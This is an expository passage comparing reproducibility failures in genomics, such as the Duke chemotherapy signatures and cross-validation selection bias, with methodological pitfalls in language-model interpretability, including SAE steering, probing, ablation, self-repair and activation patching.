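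Missing data also make it harder to compare a new study with old ones. *Transcription Analysis of the Myometrium of Labouring and Non-Labouring Women*, a study of womb muscle, found ten earlier studies suitable for comparison but could get raw data for only two. Both of these replicated in part. Of the genes that had changed in labour, 64% from one study and 32% from the other also changed significantly, and in the same direction, in the new samples. About one in eight would match by chance if rises and falls were equally common, because the new study found significant changes in a quarter of all the genes compared.

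### The Duke chemotherapy signatures

In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University announced a method for predicting which chemotherapy drugs would work for a cancer patient. They took laboratory cell lines that were sensitive or resistant to a drug, picked the genes whose expression differed most between the two groups, and used those genes to classify patients' tumours. In the field's best-known reanalysis, *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, Baggerly and Coombes (2009) used the published figures, data and software to reconstruct what the Duke team had actually done.

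For the drug cisplatin, Baggerly and Coombes plotted the published signature genes across 30 cell lines and saw no difference between sensitive and resistant ones. Some of the Duke team's earlier gene lists had been off by one row, so they replaced each gene with the next one in the table, and the two groups then separated clearly. To find out which cell lines the team had used, they guessed a set, ran Duke's software on it and counted how many of the 45 shifted genes it returned. They then changed one cell line at a time, always making the change that raised the count most. The count rose from 30 to 41, and the software reproduced the published figure exactly.

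The Duke team had singled out the remaining four genes as biologically plausible, because some of them help repair the DNA damage that cisplatin causes. But the software had not selected these genes, and the arrays in the experiment lacked the probes for two of them. The shift made the published gene names wrong, but it need not have affected the predictions, since the software used the correct rows.

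Reversed labels were more dangerous because a signature built on them, if it worked, would recommend a drug to the patients least likely to benefit. For doxorubicin, the Duke team reported 23 sensitive and 99 resistant patients in its test data, while the original source had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. In the training data, a cell line named for its resistance to the drug was labeled sensitive. Baggerly and Coombes found at least one reversal for every drug they could check in more than one source.

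The doxorubicin test set listed 122 samples, but only 84 were distinct, and some of those were labeled both sensitive and resistant. The team published two corrections, but its new list of 95 samples still had 15 duplicates, six of them with contradictory labels.

A later study of breast cancer patients seemed to validate the method. It reported an AUC of 0.943 for its best predictor, meaning a patient who responded to treatment had a 94.3% chance of scoring higher than one who didn't. Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348, which is worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. Their figure is approximate because they had to match genes between two kinds of array and rewrite part of the model. However, they also tried the general method without the errors they had found, and its predictions were no better than chance.

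By then, Duke was using the signatures in clinical trials. One trial used them to choose between cisplatin and pemetrexed for lung cancer patients, but the pemetrexed signature had reversed labels. Duke suspended its trials in late 2009 and restarted them after a review. It ended them in 2010, after a newsletter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. *Nature Medicine* retracted the original paper in January 2011, and other journals retracted related ones. In 2015, the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had falsified data. Baggerly and Coombes had described the errors as simple mix-ups, and rerunning an analysis often doesn't reveal whether an error was an accident or fraud.

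Similar mix-ups are easy to make with activations. A widely used software library for open models returns the token embeddings as the first entry in its list of layers, so entry 12 is the output of what many researchers call layer 11. An SAE applied to the wrong layer will still return active latents, but a researcher can check for this error by comparing the SAE's reconstruction error with the published value. A researcher can also flip the sign of a steering direction by mistake, which is equivalent to swapping "sensitive" and "resistant". Baggerly and Coombes recommend using names instead of codes such as 0 and 1, keeping those names attached to the data, and writing reports as scripts that anyone can rerun.

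### Choosing genes before cross-validation

Rerunning an analysis won't help if the method is biased. A common case involves cross-validation, which researchers use when they have too few samples for a separate test set. In tenfold cross-validation, they divide the samples into ten parts, build the classifier on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. Many researchers used all the samples to pick the genes that best separated the classes, and only then began cross-validation. The labels of the test samples had therefore influenced the classifier, a form of leakage called selection bias.

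Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003), in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, demonstrated the problem with simulated data. A version in Simon, in *Myths about the Development and Validation of Predictive Classifiers*, has 14 samples with random values for 6,000 genes. It calls the first seven samples class 1 and the rest class 2, then builds a classifier from the ten genes that differ most. Among 6,000 unrelated genes, the top ten will have z-values of about 3.4 on average. If there are $n$ samples per class and the classifier combines $k$ genes, the distance between the two class averages, in standard deviations, is roughly

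$$3.4\sqrt{\frac{2k}{n}} = 3.4\sqrt{\frac{20}{7}} \approx 5.7$$

A cutoff halfway between the averages would misclassify almost none of the 14 samples. Leaving one sample out at this stage makes little difference, because that sample helped to select the genes and so tends to fall on the correct side. A new sample would be equally likely to fall on either side. In the 2003 simulation, the classifier made no errors in about 90% of the random datasets when the researchers selected the genes before cross-validation. When they selected the genes again in every round, it misclassified about half the samples, as expected for random data.

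Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, found the same bias in real measurements. They took 40 colon tumours and 22 normal samples and shuffled the labels 20 times. Selecting genes on all the samples gave an average cross-validated error close to zero with 128 genes and around 10% with eight. Selecting the genes again in each round of cross-validation gave 40–45%. Random guessing in the same 40-to-22 proportions would give 46%.

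With the real labels, a three-gene classifier had an apparent error of 6.5%, but the corrected estimate for this type of classifier was about 15%. In a leukaemia dataset, the correction raised the estimated error from zero to about 5%. The genes did contain information about the disease, but the bias had exaggerated how much.

Ambroise and McLachlan also noticed that their estimate of the bias almost disappeared when they removed six colon samples with doubtful labels. They pointed out that this was to be expected, because a classifier will do well on any dataset once all the difficult samples are gone.

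In correct cross-validation, each round can select different genes, so the result estimates the error of the whole procedure, not of one gene list. It can also be more accurate than setting half the samples aside. In another of Simon's simulations, with 40 cases and 5,000 genes, the true error was 7.8%. Leaving out one case at a time gave an average estimate of 9.2%, and tenfold cross-validation gave 11.8%. Splitting the data in half gave 34.5%, probably because 20 cases were too few to find the right genes. Individual estimates varied widely, with standard deviations of about 12 percentage points even for the two cross-validation methods.

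These warnings had a limited effect at first. *Critical Review of Published Microarray Studies for Cancer Outcome and Guidelines* (Dupuy and Simon, 2007) examined 42 cancer studies from 2004, 28 of which tried to predict patients' outcomes. Of those 28, 12 of the 13 that relied on cross-validation had leaked the outcomes of held-out patients into the classifier, while none of the 15 that used a separate test set had done so.

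Thirteen of the 28 studies that clustered patients first selected genes associated with the outcome, then presented the link between clusters and outcome as a discovery. Half of the 42 studies had at least one serious flaw when inadequate correction for multiple testing is also counted. Dupuy and Simon note that a flaw in one analysis doesn't necessarily invalidate the rest of an article. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* also found that a "fairly large number" of publications still contained the bias that Ambroise and McLachlan had described.

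Researchers can also introduce bias by trying many classifiers and reporting only the best. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (Boulesteix and Strobl, 2009) tested 124 variants on data with shuffled labels, selecting genes correctly in each round. The lowest error among the variants had a median of 31% for the colon data and 41% for prostate cancer. Always answering "tumour" would give an error of 35% on the colon data, so the bias there is smaller than the 31% suggests. This bias was much smaller than the one from choosing genes in advance, at least for these 124 variants, which were often similar to one another.

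The usual remedy is nested cross-validation, which *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* tested on simulated data. An inner round of cross-validation chooses the method using only the training samples, and an outer round tests that choice on samples that weren't used to make it.

### What the reforms fixed

The failures in genomics led to public databases, reporting standards, comparisons between laboratories and stricter rules for clinical tests. Baggerly and Coombes could reconstruct the Duke analysis because public data let them match the team's unlabelled numbers to the original measurements. But requiring researchers to deposit data helps only if journals enforce the requirement, and raw measurements aren't enough if nobody can tell how they were processed. Baggerly and Coombes expected journals would eventually have to require complete scripts too.

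Reporting standards make it easier for readers to spot errors. In their checklist, for example, Dupuy and Simon tell researchers to use the test set only once, with a fully specified classifier, and to report every algorithm they tried, but a checklist can't show whether researchers did so.

The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC) project tested whether different laboratories and types of array gave similar measurements of the same RNA. The early results were reassuring, but Chen, Hsueh and colleagues (2007), in *Reproducibility of microarray data*, considered the analysis inadequate and questioned its use of correlation coefficients. Some genes are far more active than others, so two laboratories' results can be highly correlated even if they disagree considerably about individual genes. Suppose true expression levels have a standard deviation of 2 across genes on a log2 scale, and each laboratory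 adds independent measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between laboratories will be about 0.94, but their measurements of the same gene will typically differ by a factor of about 1.6.

*Randomization in Laboratory Procedure Is Key to Obtaining Reproducible Microarray Results* adds that favourable comparisons had relied on the best laboratories or on small sets of top-ranked genes. Measurements can be very consistent under strict procedures, as *Robust interlaboratory reproducibility of a gene expression signature measurement* found for a 70-gene breast cancer signature in three laboratories. This consistency is essential for a medical test, but it doesn't establish what the signature means, since laboratories could presumably also agree on a patient's score for the laughter signature.

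After the Duke case, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended in 2012 that researchers lock down a predictor before they evaluate it for clinical use. They would fix every step from the raw measurement to the final answer, including the genes, their weights and the cutoff, so that they could not adjust the rule to suit the test patients. A trial on new patients then has a fair chance of showing that a bad predictor is wrong. However, if all the responders in that trial came from one hospital, a batch effect could still make a useless predictor look good.

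### Repeating steering experiments on an open model

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2024) reported that SAEs had found interpretable latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and that researchers could use these latents to steer the model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tried to obtain similar results with Llama 3.1 8B and publicly available SAEs, which have 32,768 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. Because it used a different model and different SAEs, it was not an exact replication.

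Ronge and colleagues replicated the basic results. A latent in layer 18 was active on words related to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with the coffee latent at a steering strength of 2, it completed it with coffee. At a strength of −2, the model no longer mentioned coffee in a sentence about Swedish breakfasts where it otherwise would have. They also steered the model with latents for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists.

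Other latents were less predictable:

| Label of the latent | Steering strength | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tennis | 1 | The model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer |
| Tennis | 2 | It changed to tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 5 | The favourite drink changed to coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 6 and 8 | The model named tea first, and at 8 its grammar began to suffer |
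| Pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 and 10 | Its example of a bird changed from a hummingbird to an American robin |

Some replications failed because the labels were wrong. A latent in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent apparently represented the letters "coff", so the steering had worked but the label was wrong.

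They also compared five coffee latents in layer 18, using a list of ten words or phrases chosen to fit each latent's label. The matching latent was the most active of the five on only two of the lists. For example, someone who wanted to steer the model towards café culture couldn't reliably pick the right latent from its label.

Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. Earlier work by Anthropic had found that steering strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to a model's general abilities. Ronge and colleagues object that this doesn't show whether steering has the intended effect, since a latent that does nothing would also leave the model's abilities intact.

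Their own evidence consists of hand-picked examples that they acknowledge aren't representative, so it shows that steering can fail but not how often. They also used a single random seed, with settings that allow the model's answers to vary. Another seed might have produced soccer instead of baseball without any steering, so the result at a strength of 1 may have little to do with the tennis latent. Estimating how often steering fails would require a random sample of latents, many prompts, several seeds, and a rule set in advance for choosing the steering strength.

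### SAE probes and simple baselines

Even if a latent works, another method may work better. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on SAE latents with simpler ones, such as logistic regression on the original activations. Their paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, covers 113 classification tasks and focuses on conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, including few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differ from the training data.

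SAE probes sometimes won on individual tasks, but with 113 tasks and several methods, some wins will occur by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore selected the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test results. Adding SAE probes gave no consistent improvement. The comparison is fair because the test data did not influence the choice of method, unlike in the results that Boulesteix and Strobl warned about.

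Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on types of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that were not in its training data. Probes on SAE latents did worse, especially on those new types. The team lowered the priority of its SAE research, although it still considered SAEs useful for some purposes.

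These results may arise because an SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so its latents omit some of the information in the activations. A probe on the full activations can use that information if it has enough labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from SAEs when examples were few, although their ready-made directions could in principle help there.

Later in 2025, Kenny Peng and colleagues replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that these tests concerned concepts the researchers already had in mind. The distinction between discovering concepts and acting on known ones is reasonable, but discoveries still need to be tested on new data, and sparse autoencoders need to be compared with simpler ways of searching, such as clustering the texts or asking a language model what distinguishes two groups.

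### Choosing a layer, latent or strength on the test set

Leakage occurs in interpretability when researchers use the same examples to choose a component and to report how well it works. Suppose a researcher has 100 test texts, half favourable and half unfavourable, and searches an SAE's 32,768 latents for the one that best separates them. If every latent classifies the texts at random, the best one will still get about 70% right, but it will get only about 50% right on new texts. Training the SAE without labels doesn't prevent this, because the researcher uses the labels to pick the latent.

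Steering offers even more choices. With 32 layers and ten strengths, there are 320 combinations for a single concept. If every combination has a true success rate of 20% and the researcher tests each on 50 independent prompts, the best will typically appear to succeed about 38% of the time. Searching for a good combination still makes sense, because some are better than others, but the researcher has to measure the chosen combination's success on prompts not used in the search.

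A baseline needs as much tuning as the method it is compared with. If a researcher tries 320 settings for SAE steering but only one for a competing method, such as adding an instruction to the prompt, the comparison favours the SAE even when the final test uses new prompts.

Data can also leak between the training and test sets if a researcher assigns tokens at random, because tokens from the same document will end up in both. The duplicated patients in the Duke test data were another case of related observations being counted separately. It is safer to split activations by document and to keep prompts made from the same template in the same set. A researcher who discards failed cases after seeing the results will overstate how well a method works, as will a biologist who deletes the tumours that are hard to classify.

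Researchers should adopt the biologists' remedy and split their data into three parts. They should fit the probe on the first, choose the layer, latent and strength on the second, and use the third only once, for the final result. When labelled examples are scarce, nested cross-validation can replace the three-way split, as long as researchers repeat the search for a latent in every round.

### Results on closed models

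Ronge and colleagues could not rerun Anthropic's experiments because they had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet's internal activations, so they had to assume that different models develop similar features. If steering is unreliable in Llama, the cause could be the model, the SAEs or the way they applied the steering. Anthropic's largest SAE had about 34 million latents, roughly a thousand times as many as each of theirs. Anthropic also set a latent to a multiple of its maximum activation, so its steering strengths are not on the same scale as those used on Llama. The failures on Llama are evidence against assuming that steering works in general, but they don't show that any particular result on Claude was wrong.

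In the Duke case, outsiders had the original measurements and the software, so they were able to find that a gene list was off by one row. People outside Anthropic could not find a comparable error in the Claude 3 Sonnet results, and they can't draw a random sample of the latents to see whether the published examples are typical. A company that wants to keep its model closed could still publish the outputs for a random sample of latents, including the failures, along with every prompt and steering strength it tried. It could also run the same code on an open model and release the resulting SAE, so that others could at least check the method.

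## What interventions settle and what they leave open

Unlike most of the methods in earlier sections, steering changes the network instead of only observing it. Biologists took a similar step when they began disabling genes instead of relying on expression tables alone. Such interventions can show that a component matters, which correlation can't. They can still mislead, because a cell or a network may have a second way of doing the same thing, and an intervention can produce an effect that never occurs normally.

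### From guilt by association to knockouts

If the expression of a gene of unknown function rises and falls with that of known cell-cycle genes, biologists may guess that it also plays a role in the cell cycle. This inference, called guilt by association, is useful for choosing what to study next, but a gene's expression can follow the cell cycle closely even if the gene contributes nothing to it.

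In a knockout experiment, researchers test a gene directly by deleting or disabling it and seeing what the cell can no longer do. In 2002, Guri Giaever and colleagues described a collection of yeast strains, each lacking one gene, that covered nearly the whole genome. In four of the conditions they tested, fewer than 7% of the genes whose expression rose significantly were also needed for optimal growth. Some of the others may have mattered in ways that growth doesn't reveal, but increased expression was a poor guide to which genes the yeast needed to grow well.

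CRISPR made such experiments much easier in human cells. A short guide RNA directs a protein to a chosen gene, which the protein cuts or silences. In a pooled screen, researchers add thousands of guides to one population of cells, and most cells receive a single guide. Perturb-seq, introduced in 2016, combines pooled screens with single-cell RNA-seq, which identifies each cell's guide and measures the expression of the cell's other genes. Cells receive guides at random, so a batch effect is unlikely to correlate with which gene was targeted.

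Joseph Replogle, Jonathan Weissman and colleagues used the method in 2022 to silence nearly 10,000 genes across more than 2.5 million cells. Silencing a little-studied gene called *C7orf26* had much the same effects as silencing parts of Integrator, a group of proteins that processes RNA. Further experiments confirmed that the gene's protein belongs to Integrator. The initial inference was still guilt by association, but it compared the effects of silencing genes rather than their ordinary expression. These screens also involve so many comparisons that they need corrections for multiple testing.

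### How compensation hides a gene's role

About four in five yeast genes can be deleted without stopping growth in a nutrient-rich medium. One reason is that related genes can do the same job. For example, *CLN1*, *CLN2* and *CLN3* all help start the cell cycle. Cells lacking any one or two of them still divide, but cells lacking all three do not. Deleting the genes one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them is essential.

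Compensation can also be an active response. In 2015, Andrea Rossi, Didier Stainier and colleagues studied *egfl7*, a zebrafish gene involved in forming blood vessels. Temporarily blocking the gene caused severe defects, but most fish with a permanent mutation in it looked normal. The mutants had increased their expression of related genes, while the fish with the temporary block had not.

Biologists have two main ways to uncover such hidden roles. One is to change the conditions. In a 2008 study, Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew yeast deletion strains under more than 1,000 combinations of chemicals and stresses, and found that 97% of deletions affected growth in at least one. The other is to disable genes in pairs, as Michael Costanzo and colleagues did with more than 20 million double mutants in a 2016 study.

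### What ablation, patching and steering can show

Interpretability researchers have several interventions to choose from, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Intervention | What a clear effect shows | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablate a component | The network needs it on these inputs | What information it carries |
| Patch in its value from another input | That value is enough to change the output while the rest of the network runs normally | Whether the network normally uses this route |
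| Keep a set of components and ablate everything else | The set is sufficient by itself | Whether other sets are sufficient too |
| Steer by adding a direction | The direction can cause the behaviour | Whether it normally does |

There is a strong case for relying on these interventions, because when researchers set a component's value themselves, the topic or template of the prompt can't be the reason it changed. In GPT-2, the latent for "the keys" was strongly associated with failure, but removing it didn't improve the model's accuracy, which a correlational study could not have shown.

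Interventions on networks largely solve the problem of confounding found in correlational genomics. They don't remove sampling error, which is why Khera added e-value tests to ablations. As in biology, other components can also compensate for the one that was removed, which can hide its effect.

### Later layers that compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge. They ablated its attention layers, which move information between tokens, and measured two effects on the score of the model's preferred next token. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to that score. The total effect is how far the score falls when the layer is ablated and all later layers can respond.

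For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer might also disrupt later layers. In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less. Only the first response resembles a backup gene, but both hide the effect of the ablation. In the middle of the network, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost score.

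When later layers compensate for an ablated layer, ablation can rank layers in the wrong order of importance. Suppose one layer adds 2 points to the score, and later layers restore 70% of that when it is ablated. Suppose a second layer adds 1 point, and nothing compensates for its loss. Ablating the first layer lowers the score by 0.6 points and ablating the second lowers it by 1, so the layer that contributes less looks more important.

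Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models when they ablated single attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect. Part of it came from the network's final normalisation step, which rescales the activations, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others without any component taking over its role.

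### Two sufficient pathways

An ablation can also fail to show an effect even when nothing adapts to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, and two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy it. The output $Y$ is 1 if either unit is 1.

| Intervention | Output when $X = 0$ | Output when $X = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 |
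| Set $A$ to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 1 | 1 | 1 |

An output is overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. If either of two units can produce the output, ablating only one doesn't change it, just as deleting one *CLN* gene doesn't stop yeast from dividing.

Suppose a researcher looks for a circuit by keeping some units and setting the rest to 0. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all reproduce the network's output. If $X$ is 1 half the time, the empty circuit is wrong half the time. Choosing the smallest circuit that works rules out $\{A, B\}$, but the two units are interchangeable, so there is no reason to prefer $\{A\}$ or $\{B\}$. The explanation is non-identifiable, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, and running the same test on more inputs wouldn't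 change that.

A different intervention can distinguish these circuits. When $X = 0$ and the researcher sets $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1, but a circuit consisting only of $B$ predicts 0, which rules out $\{B\}$. Setting $B$ to 1 similarly rules out $\{A\}$, leaving $\{A, B\}$ as the only circuit that predicts every result.

We knew where the two pathways were in this example, but in a real network researchers have to search for them. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Testing all of these is feasible, but an SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs.

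### Many circuits in one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how common this ambiguity is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each performed the task perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.

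They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each might be implemented. To test a match, they changed the value of an intermediate step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The large counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. If six connections make no difference to the output, including or excluding each one gives 64 circuits that are variations on a single explanation. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added), so there are few cases in which an explanation could fail. But the two algorithms compute XOR through different intermediate steps, and the intervention test could not distinguish them.

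The problem was worse in larger networks, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

Language models may be less ambiguous for some questions. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carried the information needed for the John-and-Mary sentences. In each of five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough. GPT-2 small needed three heads, although all six models were at least 98.9% accurate. So a circuit can be the only one in its network that meets a particular criterion without being typical of networks that perform the same task.

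### Patching through an unused pathway

Patching a whole component at least uses a value that the component takes on a real input, but patching a single direction can produce a combination of activations that no real input would. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how such combinations can make an irrelevant direction look important.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units, $\mathbf{h} = (x, 0, x)$, and output $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The output always equals the input, and the third unit carries the information. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

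Suppose the input is 1, so $\mathbf{h} = (1, 0, 1)$, and a researcher patches in a value from a run with input 5, where $\mathbf{h} = (5, 0, 5)$. The researcher patches only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves the third unit unchanged. The result is $\mathbf{h} = (3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as in the run with input 5. The patch produces this output because the difference in the first unit activates the second, although neither unit normally carries information to the output.

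Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the John-and-Mary sentences, the model uses the position of the repeated name to avoid predicting it. They used optimisation to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that seemed to carry this information. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the entire MLP slightly increased it.

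The MLP's 3,072 units feed into only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed this inert part from the direction, the patch reduced the preference by only 13.5%. A direction in the running total between layers passed the same kind of check, where the patch reduced the preference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it. A reduction of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. This check is easy to run, and researchers who patch directions in an MLP should report it.

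According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied that explanations found with this optimisation method still let researchers predict and manipulate the model. That is a fair defence if the aim is control, but a pathway that only the researcher activates doesn't show how the model normally works. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may explain why edits to a model's factual knowledge can succeed in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

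### Causal abstraction on random networks

Méloux and colleagues' second test used causal abstraction, a more ambitious approach. The researcher proposes an algorithm and an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. To calculate the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, the researcher replaces a variable's value with its value from another input, in both the network and the algorithm, and counts how often the outputs agree.

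*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm matches every network that solves the task if the map can be any invertible function. The network only has to keep different inputs distinct and be able to produce every output from some set of activations. A complicated enough map can then connect the right inputs with the right outputs.

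The proof guarantees only that such a map exists, and finding it might require more data than anyone could collect. But Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on Pythia models with random weights, which can't solve the John-and-Mary task, and the non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on test examples. Like an overly flexible probe, the map can perform computation that the researcher then attributes to the network.

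Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, so allowing only linear maps helps, as does repeating the analysis on randomised networks. The linear restriction isn't a complete solution, because the misleading direction in GPT-2 was linear too. It also assumes that the network represents the relevant information linearly, which the interventions don't establish.

### Tests on a known task

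Interventions are more convincing when researchers already know a lot about the mechanism. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) evaluates SAEs on the John-and-Mary task because earlier research had identified the main attention heads and the information they pass on. Its benchmark is a dictionary built from known labels. The direction for "the correct name is Mary", for example, is the average activation on prompts where Mary is the correct name minus the average on all prompts.

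One study tested whether an SAE's latents were sufficient by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much of the model's preference for the correct name remained. It tested whether they were necessary by removing the reconstruction, leaving only the average activation and the reconstruction error. It intervened on groups of heads with the same role rather than single heads, which gave a stronger effect and left fewer heads able to compensate.

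SAEs trained on John-and-Mary sentences did well on both tests, but SAEs trained on general web text did not. In a third test, the researchers removed one latent and added another to change a single property, such as the correct name. TopK SAEs trained on the task did about as well as the labelled dictionary. SAEs with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values did much worse, so the result depended on what the SAEs had learned. The researchers also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, since an edit that replaced the whole activation would succeed without isolating any property.

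These results show that interventions can distinguish useful dictionaries from poor ones, but only for sentences built from templates and properties that the researchers chose in advance. Researchers understand few behaviours of large models well enough to run such a test.

In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) make the broader claim that the effects of interventions can be stable even when SAE latents are not. They trained small networks to solve six physics problems, such as the spread of heat, with three random starts for each problem and three SAEs for each network. Latents from different SAEs matched poorly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.35. But ablating a latent tended to affect a limited region of space and time. On the heat problem, 80% of the effect fell within 17% of the region on average, compared with 70% for principal components. Patil and colleagues conclude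 that this localisation is a property of the network rather than of a particular SAE.

The evidence for this is weak. They compared latents across SAE seeds but localisation across network seeds, so they didn't test whether localisation survives a change of SAE. The networks' output is also a weighted sum of the activations in the layer they studied. If latent $k$ has activation $z_k$ and direction $\mathbf{d}_k$, and the output weights are $\mathbf{w}$, ablating it changes the output by

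$$\Delta u = z_k\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_k)$$

The term in brackets is a constant, so the map of the effect is the map of where the latent is active. A sparse latent therefore has a localised effect by construction. By the paper's own formula, the control latents had more localised effects than the latents matched to physical concepts on four of the six problems, although Patil and colleagues describe localised effects as an advantage of the matched latents.

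### Controls for an intervention study

CRISPR screens include guides that target no gene to measure the effect of the procedure itself. The closest equivalent for steering is a random direction of equal norm, which changes the activations by the same distance. Suppose steering with a coffee latent makes a model mention coffee in 30 of 100 answers. If none of 100 random directions of the same norm produces more than two mentions, the p-value is 1/101, and the size of the change alone can't explain the result. But a random direction may have little effect on later layers, so directions from other latents, scaled to the same norm, are a stricter control.

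Ablation studies should also match latents on how often they are active. Removing a latent that is active on 5% of tokens changes 50 times as many tokens as removing one that is active on 0.1%, so it will usually do more damage. Matching average activation isn't enough, because a latent with an activation of 10 on 1% of tokens has the same average as one with an activation of 0.2 on half of them, even though their effects are spread very differently across tokens. Patil and colleagues matched their controls by average activation, which may be one reason for their confusing results.

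As with any component found by searching, researchers should measure the final effect on held-out prompts, preferably with new names and templates. But held-out prompts won't reveal an unused pathway or an overly flexible map, because both can work just as well on new inputs.

Negative results also need controls. Before concluding that a component is unimportant, researchers should ablate one known to matter, to check that the experiment can detect an effect. They should also measure the direct effect of the component in question and ablate it together with likely substitutes. If removing two heads together does far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, each probably compensates for the loss of the other.
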